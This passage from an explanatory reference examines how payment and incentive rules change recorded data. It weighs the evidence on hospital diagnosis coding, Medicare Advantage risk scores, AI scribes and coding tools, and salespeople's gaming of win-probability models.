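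The program did not cover sepsis, so a patient whose main diagnosis changed from pneumonia to sepsis dropped out of the pneumonia measure. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 pneumonia patients also have sepsis and 30% of them are readmitted, compared with 15% of the other 80. The overall rate is 18%. If the hospital records those 20 as sepsis cases, its pneumonia rate falls to 15%, and the risk model may not fully correct for losing the sickest patients. Hospitals are also usually paid more for a sepsis stay, so avoiding the penalty was not the only possible motive for recording it.

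*Changes in coding of pneumonia and impact on the hospital readmission reduction* (2019) tested whether this recoding explains the fall in pneumonia readmissions. It compared two definitions of pneumonia using discharges from 2008 to 2015. The program's original, narrow definition covered 2.3 million discharges, and a broader one, which adds certain sepsis and aspiration pneumonia cases, covered 3.6 million. Between April 2010 and September 2012, the risk-adjusted readmission rate fell by 1.07 percentage points a year under the narrow definition and by 1.28 under the broad one. If hospitals had produced the decline by moving patients out of the measure, it should have been smaller when those patients were included. CMS has used the broader definition since October 2015. Both rates are risk-adjusted, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra diagnosis slots contributed to the decline.

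Coding rules can also move patients between groups. In late 2016, new instructions required hospitals to record patients as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) cases if they had both a COPD flare-up and a lung infection. MedPAC found 71,000 more COPD admissions and 50,000 fewer pneumonia admissions in 2017 than in 2016. Reported death rates rose for both conditions, yet the combined rate fell from 14.0% to 13.9%. This can happen when the patients who move are healthier than the average pneumonia patient and sicker than the average COPD patient.

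CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) adds sepsis to the program. Hospitals will get confidential results in fiscal 2028 and 2029, and sepsis readmissions will count toward penalties from fiscal 2030. According to IHA, the first sepsis penalties will use discharges from July 2026 to June 2028, so hospitals are already recording the data.

The change will remove one way for cases to drop out of the pneumonia measure, but the new measure will depend on how hospitals record sepsis. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compared the charts of 10,334 patients at ten German hospitals with their billing codes. Only 34% of patients whose charts showed severe sepsis had a code for it. For sepsis in general, individual hospitals coded between 11% and 59% of cases.

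The coded patients were also sicker. In-hospital mortality was 42% among patients with a severe sepsis code and 28% among all those whose charts met the definition. A hospital that started coding its milder cases would therefore appear to have better survival, unless the risk model fully accounted for how ill each patient was. Schwarzkopf and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) between hospitals' adjusted death rates based on codes and those based on charts. Ten hospitals are too few for a precise correlation, and the study measured deaths, not readmissions. Still, the result is a reason to doubt comparisons that rely on codes alone when laboratory values could help confirm who was ill.

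### New York's heart surgery report cards

Hospitals can also respond this way when their reputation is at stake. In 1990 New York State began publishing hospitals' risk-adjusted death rates after coronary bypass surgery. Hospitals reported each patient's risk factors to a state registry, and the state used them to calculate each hospital's expected deaths.

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reports that the actual death rate fell from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992, while the expected rate rose from 2.62% to 3.54%. The ratio of actual to expected deaths therefore fell from 1.34 to 0.79, and the adjusted death rate fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. If the expected rate had stayed the same, the adjusted rate would have fallen by only 21%, the same as the actual rate.

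Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that recorded risk factors such as COPD and congestive heart failure became much more common after New York began publishing results. Actual deaths did fall, whatever the cause, but they argued that fuller recording explained part of the apparent improvement. Surgeons may also have operated on sicker patients as techniques improved, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed to the increase in recorded risk factors. A limit on Medicare diagnosis slots can't explain that increase, since the state collected its data separately and the increase came two decades before the new claim form.

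### The program in fiscal 2027

The latest penalties took effect on October 1, 2026. Parduhn (2026), in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*, reports that 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, are being penalized, up from 2,304, or 78%, a year earlier. CMS had expected to penalize 2,832 hospitals an average of about 0.48% of their Medicare payments, according to HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). At that rate, a hospital with $100 million in Medicare payments would lose about $480,000.

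The high share of penalized hospitals is poor evidence that care is getting worse. About half the hospitals in a group are above the median on any one measure, so with six measures, most will exceed at least one median. If every hospital cut its readmissions by a tenth, the medians would fall too, and roughly as many hospitals would be penalized.

The fiscal 2027 penalties use two years of discharges, from July 2023 to June 2025, instead of three, so a change in a hospital's coding can affect its penalty sooner. These penalties are also the first to count patients in Medicare Advantage plans, which cover more than half of all Medicare members. Medicare pays these plans more when their members' records list more illness. Unless the models adjust for this, a hospital with many Medicare Advantage patients could have a higher expected number of readmissions than one whose equally ill patients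 are mostly in traditional Medicare.

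## Payment by risk score: fuller records or inflated ones

Researchers who counted diagnoses on Medicare claims could show that hospitals recorded more illness, but not whether the patients had it. Ordinary records leave out a good deal of real illness, as the German sepsis study found, so a hospital can record much more without making any false entries.

A newly recorded diagnosis can be a real illness that costs money to treat, such as heart failure missing from earlier bills. It can also be real but trivial, such as a slightly low blood count that no doctor acted on, or it can be false. A payment formula adds the same amount in each case.

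### What one diagnosis is worth to a health plan

Doctors and hospitals include diagnosis codes in their claims to a Medicare Advantage plan, which passes the codes to CMS. CMS sorts the codes into groups of related conditions and adds a fixed amount to the member's risk score for each group, plus an amount for age and sex. It calculates these amounts from the diagnoses and costs of people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly.

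KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures partly funded, gives the example of a 73-year-old man who had treatment for diabetes and heart failure last year. His amounts add up to 1.034, and his plan gets $12,000 a year for an average member. The plan's payment for him is

payment = base rate × (sum of the amounts ÷ 1.067) × (1 − 0.059).

Dividing by 1.067 keeps the average score at 1 in the years after the one CMS used to fit the model. The 5.9% cut is the minimum Congress requires to account for plans recording more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. The resulting payment is $10,943. Suppose the plan then searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, which adds 0.186. The payment rises by $1,968, or 18%, to $12,911.

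Even if the man does have morbid obesity, the extra $1,968 may be too much. The 0.186 reflects the added cost of traditional Medicare patients whose doctors recorded the condition. Those doctors need to list only the diagnoses that support the services they bill for, so they probably tend to record the cases that needed care. A plan that also records milder cases gets the rate for serious cases for them. The earlier hospital example with mild diabetes had the same problem.

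Plans can also collect diagnoses through *health risk assessments*, questionnaires that members fill out about their health. Plans can submit any condition these turn up, even if nobody treated it that year. They can also run *chart reviews*, in which staff or AI tools search medical records for conditions missing from the claims. KFF found that chart reviews raised the payment for one in six members. A search only for missing diagnoses doesn't look for those that should be removed, just as a loan officer who rechecks only rejected applications doesn't look for mistaken approvals.

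### How MedPAC measures coding intensity

MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that Medicare will pay the plans $615 billion in 2026, about $76 billion more than the same members would cost in traditional Medicare. MedPAC attributes $57 billion of the gap to *favorable selection*, meaning that the people who join these plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. That would happen even if every diagnosis were correct. MedPAC attributes another $22 billion to coding intensity. The two add up to $3 billion more than the gap because, without these effects, the plans would have cost slightly less than traditional Medicare.

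To estimate coding intensity, MedPAC compares the plans' members with people in traditional Medicare who match them in age, sex, Medicaid eligibility, and whether they live in an institution. It assumes the two groups are about equally ill, so it attributes a higher average score in the plans mainly to coding. For example, if these characteristics alone would give plan members an average score of 0.98, against 1.00 in traditional Medicare, but their actual average is 1.08, their scores are about 10% too high (1.08 ÷ 0.98 = 1.10).

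MedPAC also projects that scores will be about 10% too high in 2026. After the 5.9% cut, they are still 1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035 times what they should be, an excess that MedPAC rounds to 4%. That excess accounts for the $22 billion.

The remainder is small enough to depend heavily on the assumption of equal health. The $22 billion would disappear if plan members were 3.5% sicker than their age and other characteristics suggest, and would roughly double if they were 3.5% healthier.

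MedPAC lists both fuller documentation and fraud among the causes of the extra diagnoses, and says the available data often can't separate them. It argues that the payments are too high whatever the cause, because CMS sets the amounts from traditional Medicare's records.

Insurers differ widely in how intensely they code. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose coding intensity was below the 5.9% cut, so the cut took too much from those plans. Eight insurers coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare. Differences in members' health could explain part of this range, but differences in how insurers collect diagnoses seem likelier to explain most of it.

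### The insurers' objections

AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, disputed MedPAC's estimate that 2025 scores were still 10% too high after the cut. AHIP's *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) points out that CMS did its own analysis and decided the minimum cut of 5.9% was enough for 2026. AHIP reasons that CMS would have cut scores further if they were really 10% too high.

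KFF reports that CMS staff have since applied MedPAC's method to 2022 data and found, as MedPAC did, that scores that year were 10% too high after the cut. They estimated that the excess would still have been 1.5% to 2.0% if the revised payment model, which CMS phased in from 2024, had been in full use. MedPAC's 4% estimate for 2026 also reflects the revised model, and allows for growth in coding since 2022. AHIP's doubts about the 2025 figure had some basis, since MedPAC lowered its estimate partly because newer data showed scores growing more slowly. But the remaining disagreement is over a few percentage points.

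Two other reports challenge MedPAC's account of who joins the plans. A study by the data company Inovalon, supported by AHIP, compared 10,287 people who joined a Medicare Advantage plan at 65 with 35,243 similar people in traditional Medicare. Inovalon used their earlier insurance records to see how ill they were before either program had recorded anything. It concluded that the plans attract costlier members. FTI Consulting, with support from AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, criticized MedPAC for estimating selection from traditional Medicare data alone.

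Lieberman and Ginsburg reply to both in Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026). They note that Inovalon's sample covers only people who had continuous insurance before 65 and joined a plan within three months of their birthday, so it leaves out millions of members who joined later or qualify through disability. Against FTI, they argue that the plans' own records of care are too incomplete to compare with traditional Medicare claims, and that MedPAC has since fixed several of the gaps FTI listed, such as leaving out patients with kidney failure. Ginsburg is a former vice chair of MedPAC, and both writers worked on another study that FTI criticized, so they aren't neutral either. They make a convincing case that Inovalon's sample doesn't represent the whole program, but records from before 65 are still a good way to test whether members are equally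 ill.

### The same people under two payment rules

In *Upcoding* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2020), the economists Geruso and Layton measured the difference in coding without assuming that members of the two programs were equally healthy. They relied on the fact that switching programs doesn't change how ill a county's residents are. Suppose a county has 1,000 Medicare members with an average true score of 1.00, and the share in private plans grows from 20% to 30%. If both programs record illness alike, the county's average score stays at 1.00 whoever moves. If private plans produce scores 10% higher for the same people, the average rises from 1.02 to 1.03. Geruso and Layton could therefore estimate the difference in coding from the size of the rise.

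They estimated that members of private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. They also followed people in Massachusetts from their earlier insurance into Medicare at 65, and scores rose more for those who chose private plans. Coding was more intense where insurers and doctors had closer business ties, which suggests that insurers need doctors' cooperation to collect more diagnoses.

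The study is strong evidence that payment rules change what goes into the record. It can't show whether private plans recorded too many diagnoses or traditional Medicare recorded too few. Geruso and Layton use "upcoding" for the whole difference, including accurate diagnoses, so their estimate measures what this reference calls coding intensity.

### Severity groups for hospital stays

Private insurers and Medicare usually pay a hospital a fixed price per stay, based on the patient's *diagnosis-related group*. The main diagnosis or operation determines the family of groups, and secondary diagnoses can move the stay into a more severe, higher-priced group within that family. The price reflects the expected cost of treating such patients, so the group works like a score.

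Suppose an insurer pays $9,000 for an ordinary delivery and $11,000 for one with a complication. If a hospital with 1,000 deliveries a year records anemia in 83 more of them, and none of those women had another qualifying complication, it earns $166,000 more.

AI has made secondary diagnoses easier to find. An *AI scribe*, or ambient listening tool, records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note. Coding software then searches the notes, laboratory results and lists of past problems, and proposes diagnoses to bill. Before these tools, hospitals did this work by hand, and recorded severity was already rising. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, cite research that found more hospital stays in the most severe groups between 2012 and 2016 without a matching rise in how ill patients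 were.

Wennberg and colleagues did their study for Blue Health Intelligence, a data company. According to BenefitsPRO (2026), its owners include the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member insurers pay the hospital bills the study examines. The study uses those insurers' claims for hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025. It counts a stay as complex if a secondary diagnosis moved it into a more severe group.

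The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the largest increases, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. Because the first group was selected for its growth, it was certain to show a large rise, and some of that rise will be chance. The group also started lower, so part of the rise could be hospitals that had kept poor records catching up. But it passed the other hospitals at the end of 2023 and finished 4.4 points above them, which catching up alone doesn't explain.

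Wennberg and colleagues estimate that coding accounts for about a fifth of the 9% rise in hospital costs per member from 2023 to 2024. They compared actual spending with what it would have been if the share of complex stays had not changed. This method counts any real increase in illness as coding, so the estimate is probably too high.

### Anemia after childbirth

Because severity can rise for good reasons, Wennberg and colleagues looked for a condition whose treatment would appear on the bill. They chose anemia from blood loss after childbirth, for which doctors often give a transfusion. The table compares hospitals where the share of deliveries with recorded anemia grew by more than 30% with the other hospitals.

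| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anemia recorded | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion given | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia recorded | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion given | 1.1% | 1.1% |

For every 1,000 deliveries, the fast-growing hospitals recorded 83 more cases of anemia and gave about 4 more transfusions, so most of the new cases were evidently not serious enough for a transfusion. Wennberg and colleagues call the transfusion rate flat, but it rose by half from a low level, so a few of the new cases may have been serious.

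These diagnoses could still be accurate. Doctors usually treat milder anemia with iron, which insurers' claims may not show, and coding rules also allow a hospital to report a condition that staff only tested for or monitored. *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, published in RACmonitor, a trade publication for hospital billing staff, notes that this kind of anemia is a common secondary diagnosis, especially after a cesarean. The fast-growing hospitals began with about half the rate of the others, so some of them had probably been missing real cases. But their rate then rose well above the others', as it had for complex stays.

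One Blue Cross plan audited the charts of maternity cases at a hospital system where recorded anemia had risen from 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of the system's maternity patients in 2024 had anemia and were coded for it, which is much closer to the 2022 rate than to the 2024 one.

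This is the most direct evidence of upcoding in the study, but it comes from one extreme case. The insurer that pays the bills also ran the audit, using its own obstetrician. Wennberg and colleagues don't give the number of charts or the criteria. The insurer didn't audit an ordinary hospital for comparison. If half the anemia cases at an ordinary hospital also failed the same criteria, the excess at this system would look smaller.

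The evidence for a link to AI is weaker than the evidence on coding, because Wennberg and colleagues had no data on which hospitals used which tools. They relied on the timing, surveys of AI use, and press releases from hospitals and vendors.

### The $942 million estimate and the hospitals' reply

In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association published a larger estimate. According to *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026), its member insurers, which cover more than 100 million people, paid $942 million more over 2024 and 2025 because hospitals recorded more severe illness than in 2023. That is less than $5 per member per year. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of the total. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, recorded partial blockages rose by 55% and recorded excess acid in the body rose by 33% between early 2023 and late 2025.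 Recorded anemia also rose, but transfusions did not.

The $942 million measures the rise in recorded severity, and the Association hasn't worked out how much of that rise AI caused. Luke Chalker, who directs its data science, told CNBC that several factors contribute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Muoio's *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, the Association's head of clinical affairs, conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding more likely. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals used to miss, while others raise the payment without changing the patient's care.

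Companies that sell the tools say the tools correct years of incomplete records, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The American Hospital Association, a trade group, argues in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that hospital patients are older and have more chronic disease, that simpler cases now get treatment outside the hospital, and that changes in coding rules have led to more specific diagnoses. It also says that AI makes coding more accurate and that clinicians remain legally responsible for the coding.

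Simple cases have moved out of hospitals, and MedPAC found signs of this among heart failure patients. But that shift doesn't explain the maternity figures, because women still give birth in hospitals. An aging population explains little of those figures either, and recorded anemia hardly changed at most hospitals in the same years. The Association also cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the *case-mix index*, a standard measure of how sick patients are. Hospitals' own diagnosis codes determine that index, so fuller coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

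Its complaint about the insurers is harder to dismiss. Many of them argue that their members are sicker when defending their own risk-score payments, but that patients are no sicker when disputing hospital bills. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association supported FTI's criticism of MedPAC and published the $942 million estimate. Insurers have also faced legal action over their own coding. Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare in May 2026 over diagnoses in its Medicaid program, and Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to resolve federal allegations about Medicare Advantage.

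### AI scribes and the level of a doctor's visit

Doctors bill office visits at levels based on the complexity of their decisions or the time they spend, and higher levels pay more. The visit level doesn't count toward a risk score, but an AI scribe's note supports both the level and any diagnoses that somebody later takes from it.

*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, a study by the health data company Trilliant Health, covers six large health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. At one system, 80% of new patients' visits were billed at those levels by 2024.

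Scribes can't explain all of this. Most health systems adopted them only in the last few years of the period, and a 2021 rule change let doctors choose the level by decision-making or time instead of by how much history and examination they documented. The study has no comparison group, but Trilliant Health's earlier national analysis found that the share of established patients' office visits at the second-highest level rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That is close to the rise at some of the six systems, so much of the increase would probably have happened without scribes.

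Trilliant Health thinks fraud is unlikely because unrelated health systems or their vendors would have had to conspire. But vendors that separately design tools around the same payment rules could push visit levels up without any conspiracy or false entry. Trilliant Health's practical suggestion is better, because a scribe leaves a digital record of each visit that an auditor can use to compare what the doctor and patient discussed with what the doctor billed.

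Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, compared physicians who adopted AI scribes with those who did not, using nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians between January 2023 and April 2025. The 698 adopters billed 5.8% more *relative value units*, the units Medicare uses to price services, than the others did. The gain was worth about $3,044 a year per physician, far below the $13,000 per clinician that one vendor advertises.

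Adopters also saw 2.8% more patients, so roughly half of the extra billing came from extra visits. The rest, about 2.9% more per visit, could come from additional care or higher coding, and the researchers say they can't tell which. The physicians chose to adopt the scribes and all worked in one health system, so they may differ from other doctors.

Insurers denied the two groups' claims at the same rate. This is reassuring about the paperwork, but it can't show whether the care matched the bill, because insurers judge a claim mostly by the note, and a scribe improves the note.

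### Tests that would tell the two apart

Insurers can easily check whether a diagnosis has matching treatment, because they already have the bills. The check works best for conditions that nearly always require treatment that gets billed. For milder conditions, it will wrongly classify some real diagnoses as inflated, as it may have done with anemia.

A chart audit compares the code with the evidence in the medical record. To be convincing, it needs a random sample of charts, criteria set in advance, reviewers who don't know which hospital or period a chart comes from, and ordinary hospitals for comparison. Auditors should also count the illnesses that coders missed, because an audit of recorded diagnoses alone can find upcoding but not undercoding. Laboratory results help, since coders don't produce them, although one abnormal value may not indicate a significant illness. If an AI tool wrote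 the note, auditors also need the recording or the test results, because the note can contain the same error as the code.

A third check uses later costs and deaths, so it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of a chart. Suppose a plan has 1,000 members. It has recorded heart failure for 100 of them, who cost an average of $24,000 each per year, while the other 900 average $10,000. Total spending is $11.4 million a year. The plan then searches its charts and records heart failure for another 100 members, but nobody's health or care changes.

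If the new cases are real and as serious as the old ones, the 200 members with the diagnosis still cost $24,000 each on average. The remaining 800 now average $8,250, because that group no longer includes the costly undiagnosed cases. If the new cases are ordinary members with a false diagnosis, the average for the 200 falls to $17,000 and the remaining 800 still average $10,000. A model fitted to the old records would predict $12.8 million either way, so the plan is overpaid by $1.4 million even if every diagnosis is true. But the new records separate high-cost members from low-cost ones better than the old records did if the added diagnoses are true, and worse if they are false.

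The same comparison works with deaths, which are hard to miscode. The comparison can mislead if the new diagnosis leads to better care, because patients may then live longer and cost less than expected for their illness.

| Study | Who produced or funded it | Check on whether the added illness was real |
|---|---|---|
| MedPAC | Commission that advises Congress | None; assumes similar people are equally ill |
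| Geruso and Layton | University economists | None; compares recorded illness under two payment rules |
| Wennberg and colleagues | Company part-owned by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association | Transfusions, plus one insurer's chart audit |
| September 2026 estimate, as Niasse reports it | Blue Cross Blue Shield Association | Transfusions |
| Trilliant Health | The company itself | None |
| UCSF | University, with a private gift | Claim denials, which test the paperwork |

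None of these studies checked whether patients with newly recorded diagnoses went on to cost more or die sooner. Sukul and colleagues came closest in their work on hospital penalties, which found that fuller records predicted readmission only slightly better. This is hard to check for Medicare Advantage because the plans' records of care are incomplete. It would be easier for the Blue Cross insurers, which pay the same mothers' later bills and could compare mothers who had newly recorded anemia with mothers who had none.

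## Sales pipelines: win probabilities and the people who feed them

A company can check a win probability more easily than an insurer can check a diagnosis, because within months the customer has either signed or not. But there is much less direct evidence of gaming in sales than in lending or hospital care. Deal records are private, and much of the information about sales scoring comes from companies that sell the software, whose success figures can't replace independent tests. Most published studies either evaluate a win model without examining any link to pay or measure how pay rules distort selling where no model is involved.

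### How a model scores a deal

A large technology company relied on its salespeople to rate their own deals before late 2013, when it began sending them scores from a model as well. *On Machine Learning towards Predictive Sales Pipeline Analytics* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the model, which estimates the chance that a deal will close within the next two weeks and issues new scores every week until week 11 of a 13-week quarter.

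Some of its inputs describe the deal, such as its size, industry, region, product and sales stage. The others come from the database's log, which records each time a salesperson logs in and views or updates a deal. Yan and colleagues had noticed that salespeople often return to a deal many times shortly before it closes. The model therefore gives each deal a rate of winning, λ, that jumps with every logged visit and then fades:

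λ(t) = μh(x) + Σ a·w·e^(−w(t − tᵢ)).

Here h(x) is a logistic function of the deal's features, and μ scales it. Each tᵢ is the time of a past visit, a is the total amount one visit adds, and w is how fast the effect fades. Adding up the rate over the next two weeks gives Λ, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−Λ).

Suppose a deal's features give it a rate of 0.05 a week, so Λ is 0.10 and the probability is 9.5%. With a = 0.03 and w = 1 per week, a salesperson who opens the record five times today adds 0.13 to Λ, which raises the probability to 20.5%. Opening the record only to raise the score is gaming, like the needless customer calls described earlier.

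The same company used a simpler model for its services deals. *Sales pipeline win propensity prediction* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2015) fitted a logistic regression to weekly copies of the database to estimate the chance of winning a deal before the quarter ends. A deal that stays open for five weeks appears in the training data five times. The model multiplies the week number by inputs such as the sales stage and the deal's owner, so the same stage can affect the estimate differently in week 2 and week 12.

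Rezazadeh (2020), in *A Generalized Flow for B2B Sales Predictive Modeling*, built a model on Microsoft's Azure platform for a global consulting firm, using 25,578 deals that closed between January 2015 and August 2019. The firm had won about 58% of them. The database held 20 fields per deal. Rezazadeh added past results for each value of the categorical fields, such as the number of deals a salesperson had led, the share won and their average value, for a total of 137 inputs. The model combines these by averaging many sets of decision trees. Salespeople also had to enter their own win probability for every deal, but Rezazadeh left these estimates out of the training data so that they would not bias the model.

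| Input | Which company's model | What the salesperson controls |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's industry, project or sales region | Both | Little, since others can check these |
| Deal value | Both | The estimate, until the customer signs |
| Expected length of the project | Consulting firm | The estimate |
| Sales stage | Technology company | When to move the deal forward |
| Age of the deal | Technology company | When to create the record |
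| Logins, views and updates | Technology company | All of them |
| Salesperson's past win rate | Consulting firm | Which doubtful deals to leave out |
| Salesperson's own probability | Neither | All of it |

The consulting firm's model leaves less room for gaming because it uses neither the sales stage nor the activity log, but its win rates can still mislead. One salesperson in Rezazadeh's examples had won all 1,908 recorded deals, while another had won about half of 3,788. The perfect record may reflect small routine orders, since the average value was low, but a salesperson who records deals only after customers agree would also win 100% of them.

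### Models against salespeople's own estimates

Yan and colleagues compared the technology company's model with the salespeople's ratings in the third quarter of 2013, before anyone in sales had seen the model's scores, and again in the fourth quarter, after their release. The table gives the AUC for each group of deals.

| Deals | Salespeople, before | Model, before | Salespeople, after | Model, after |
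|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging markets, hardware | 0.608 | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.729 |
| Emerging markets, software | 0.586 | 0.701 | 0.618 | 0.715 |
| Mature markets, hardware | 0.665 | 0.741 | 0.689 | 0.751 |
| Mature markets, software | 0.649 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.749 |

The model ranked deals better in every group. Part of its advantage may come from the salespeople, because the log records which deals they keep returning to, whatever rating they enter. If so, the log resembles the first entries at the European bank, which were informative because loan officers didn't know anyone kept them. Salespeople who learn that visits raise the score have a reason to make extra visits.

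After the release, both the model and the salespeople ranked deals more accurately. Some salespeople said they checked the model's score before entering their own, so their estimates are no longer independent of the model's. Yan and colleagues think the model's improvement may come from salespeople putting more effort into deals with high scores, which would make those scores come true. But the share of deals won also rose in all four groups, by 1.8 to 3.4 points, and the last quarter of the year is often busy for closing deals. Comparing two quarters can't separate these causes. The developers' estimate that the model brought in up to $43.2 million in 2013 comes from an internal evaluation, so it deserves the same caution as a vendor's figure.

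For services deals, the salespeople beat the model in two of eight regions in the first quarter of 2014. Their larger lead was in North America, where they averaged 0.713 against the model's 0.638 on a measure of how many won deals sit near the top of the ranked list. The model was ahead there the next quarter.

At the consulting firm, Rezazadeh compared forecasts for 846 new deals that closed over three months. The model correctly predicted whether the firm would win 83% of the time, and the salespeople did so 63% of the time. The reported error rates imply that the firm won roughly 70% of these deals, so predicting a win every time would have been more accurate than the salespeople's forecasts. The salespeople erred mainly by being too pessimistic, predicting losses for 41% of the deals that the firm went on to win. This could reflect deliberate understatement, early guesses that nobody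 updated, or the cut-off that turned their probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts.

When deals are weighted by contract value, the result reverses slightly, with the salespeople right 77% of the time and the model 75%. Salespeople apparently judged the large deals well, and those matter most to a revenue forecast. The model had done better on old deals held back for testing, where it was right 85% to 87% of the time. However, Rezazadeh seems to have calculated the past win rates before setting those deals aside, so the deals' outcomes would have fed into the model's inputs, which makes the new deals the fairer test.

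### Inflated deals and hidden deals

At the technology company, Yan and colleagues saw many salespeople deliberately misstate their ratings. Some rated a deal too low so that colleagues who could also reach the client would not compete for it. Others rated deals too high because their managers judged them on measures besides the revenue they finally won. The researchers don't say how many did either. Rezazadeh describes the same two motives but cites Yan and colleagues for them, so that account is not independent evidence.

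Salespeople may also hide or delay business to keep their quotas low, a practice called *sandbagging*. Yan and colleagues write that a company can adjust the quota when the estimated quality of the pipeline changes.

Even when understated and overstated win probabilities cancel out in the total, they can badly distort the ranking of deals. Suppose 100 deals each have a 50% chance of closing, but their owners enter 30%. Another 100 each have a 20% chance, but their owners enter 40% because they want help from a specialist. The forecast is 30 + 40 = 70 wins, and on average 50 + 20 = 70 deals close, so a finance director who checks only the total will see nothing wrong. But the ranking is reversed, with an AUC of 0.34 where honest entries would give 0.66, and the specialists will go to the worse deals.

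Some salespeople keep deals out of the database until late in the sale. *Gaming the Numbers*, a sales consultant's blog post from Partners in Excellence, describes managers who cared only about deals close to signing. Their salespeople kept private lists and entered each deal only when it reached the contracting stage. This is an anecdote, but it shows how a model's estimates could be wrong even if every entry is true. Suppose salespeople pursue 100 deals and win 40, but record only the 45 that reach contracting. The database then shows a win rate of 89% instead of 40%. If a new colleague enters deals at the first meeting, a model trained on this data without the sales stage as an input will give them far too high a chance.

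*How Salespeople Game the System* (Gardner, Wong and Butler, 2025) draws on interviews in several industries to sort the gaming of sales incentives into eight common categories, including sandbagging, falsified data and fake customers. The list doesn't show how common each one is. Fake customers would be especially damaging to a model because the database would record sales that never happened, making the outcomes used for training false as well as the inputs.

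The managers who review these entries can have similar motives. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used records from 244 firms that process sales pay through the same online service. Sales managers who were close to their own quota had a personal reason to lower the quotas of weak subordinates and keep them on staff. Benson estimates that this incentive explains 13% to 15% of such quota adjustments and retentions.

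### Deals timed to suit the commission

The best-measured distortion in sales is in the timing of deals. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers sell more at the end of their fiscal year and less at the beginning than in the middle, even after accounting for seasonal patterns. Pay for salespeople and executives typically doesn't rise in a straight line with revenue, which gives them a reason to shift sales and effort between periods. Oyer's data cover whole companies, so they can't show which employees shifted particular sales.

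In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) studied data on individual deals at one large seller of business software. According to Kwak's summary in *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), the data cover nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, averaging about $350,000 each. The commission rate rose as a salesperson's total sales grew.

If the commission is 5% on the first $1 million in a quarter and 10% on anything above that, a salesperson with two $1 million deals earns $100,000 by closing them in separate quarters and $150,000 by closing both in the same quarter. If the second customer will sign early only for a 20% discount, the salesperson still earns $130,000, while the company receives $200,000 less from the customer and pays $30,000 more in commission.

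For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned if it had closed a quarter earlier or later, and compared this with the discount. Salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing paid them more. This mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue, and Larkin's checks ruled out the possibility that the company was deliberately charging customers different prices. A reader of Kwak's post with 25 years in the industry objected that salespeople usually need approval for such large discounts, and that executives chasing quarterly numbers do more to cause them. That may well be true of other companies, but pressure from executives doesn't easily explain why the discounts in Larkin's data followed each salesperson's own commission.

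Salespeople who think they can't make the current quota also have a reason to save their effort for the next period, according to Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair's research at a contact lens manufacturer (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2011).

Timing a deal changes the outcome itself, so it isn't gaming the score in the narrow sense. It still makes a win probability less reliable, because the technology company's models estimate the chance of a win within a set period. Two otherwise identical deals can have very different chances of closing by the end of March if one salesperson is just short of a higher commission rate and the other has no hope of reaching it. The services model includes the deal's owner, which can capture that person's habits, but the published inputs don't include how close the owner is to quota.

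### Leads that get unequal attention

A sales model learns from customers whom salespeople chose to pursue or ignore. INFORMS's *To Avoid Wasting Money on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a client, a business software seller, that wanted to know which leads, or potential customers, deserved the most effort. Of the highest-scoring tenth of leads, 25% became customers within three months, compared with 5% of all leads. The client concluded that salespeople who focused on those leads would sell five times as much for the same effort.

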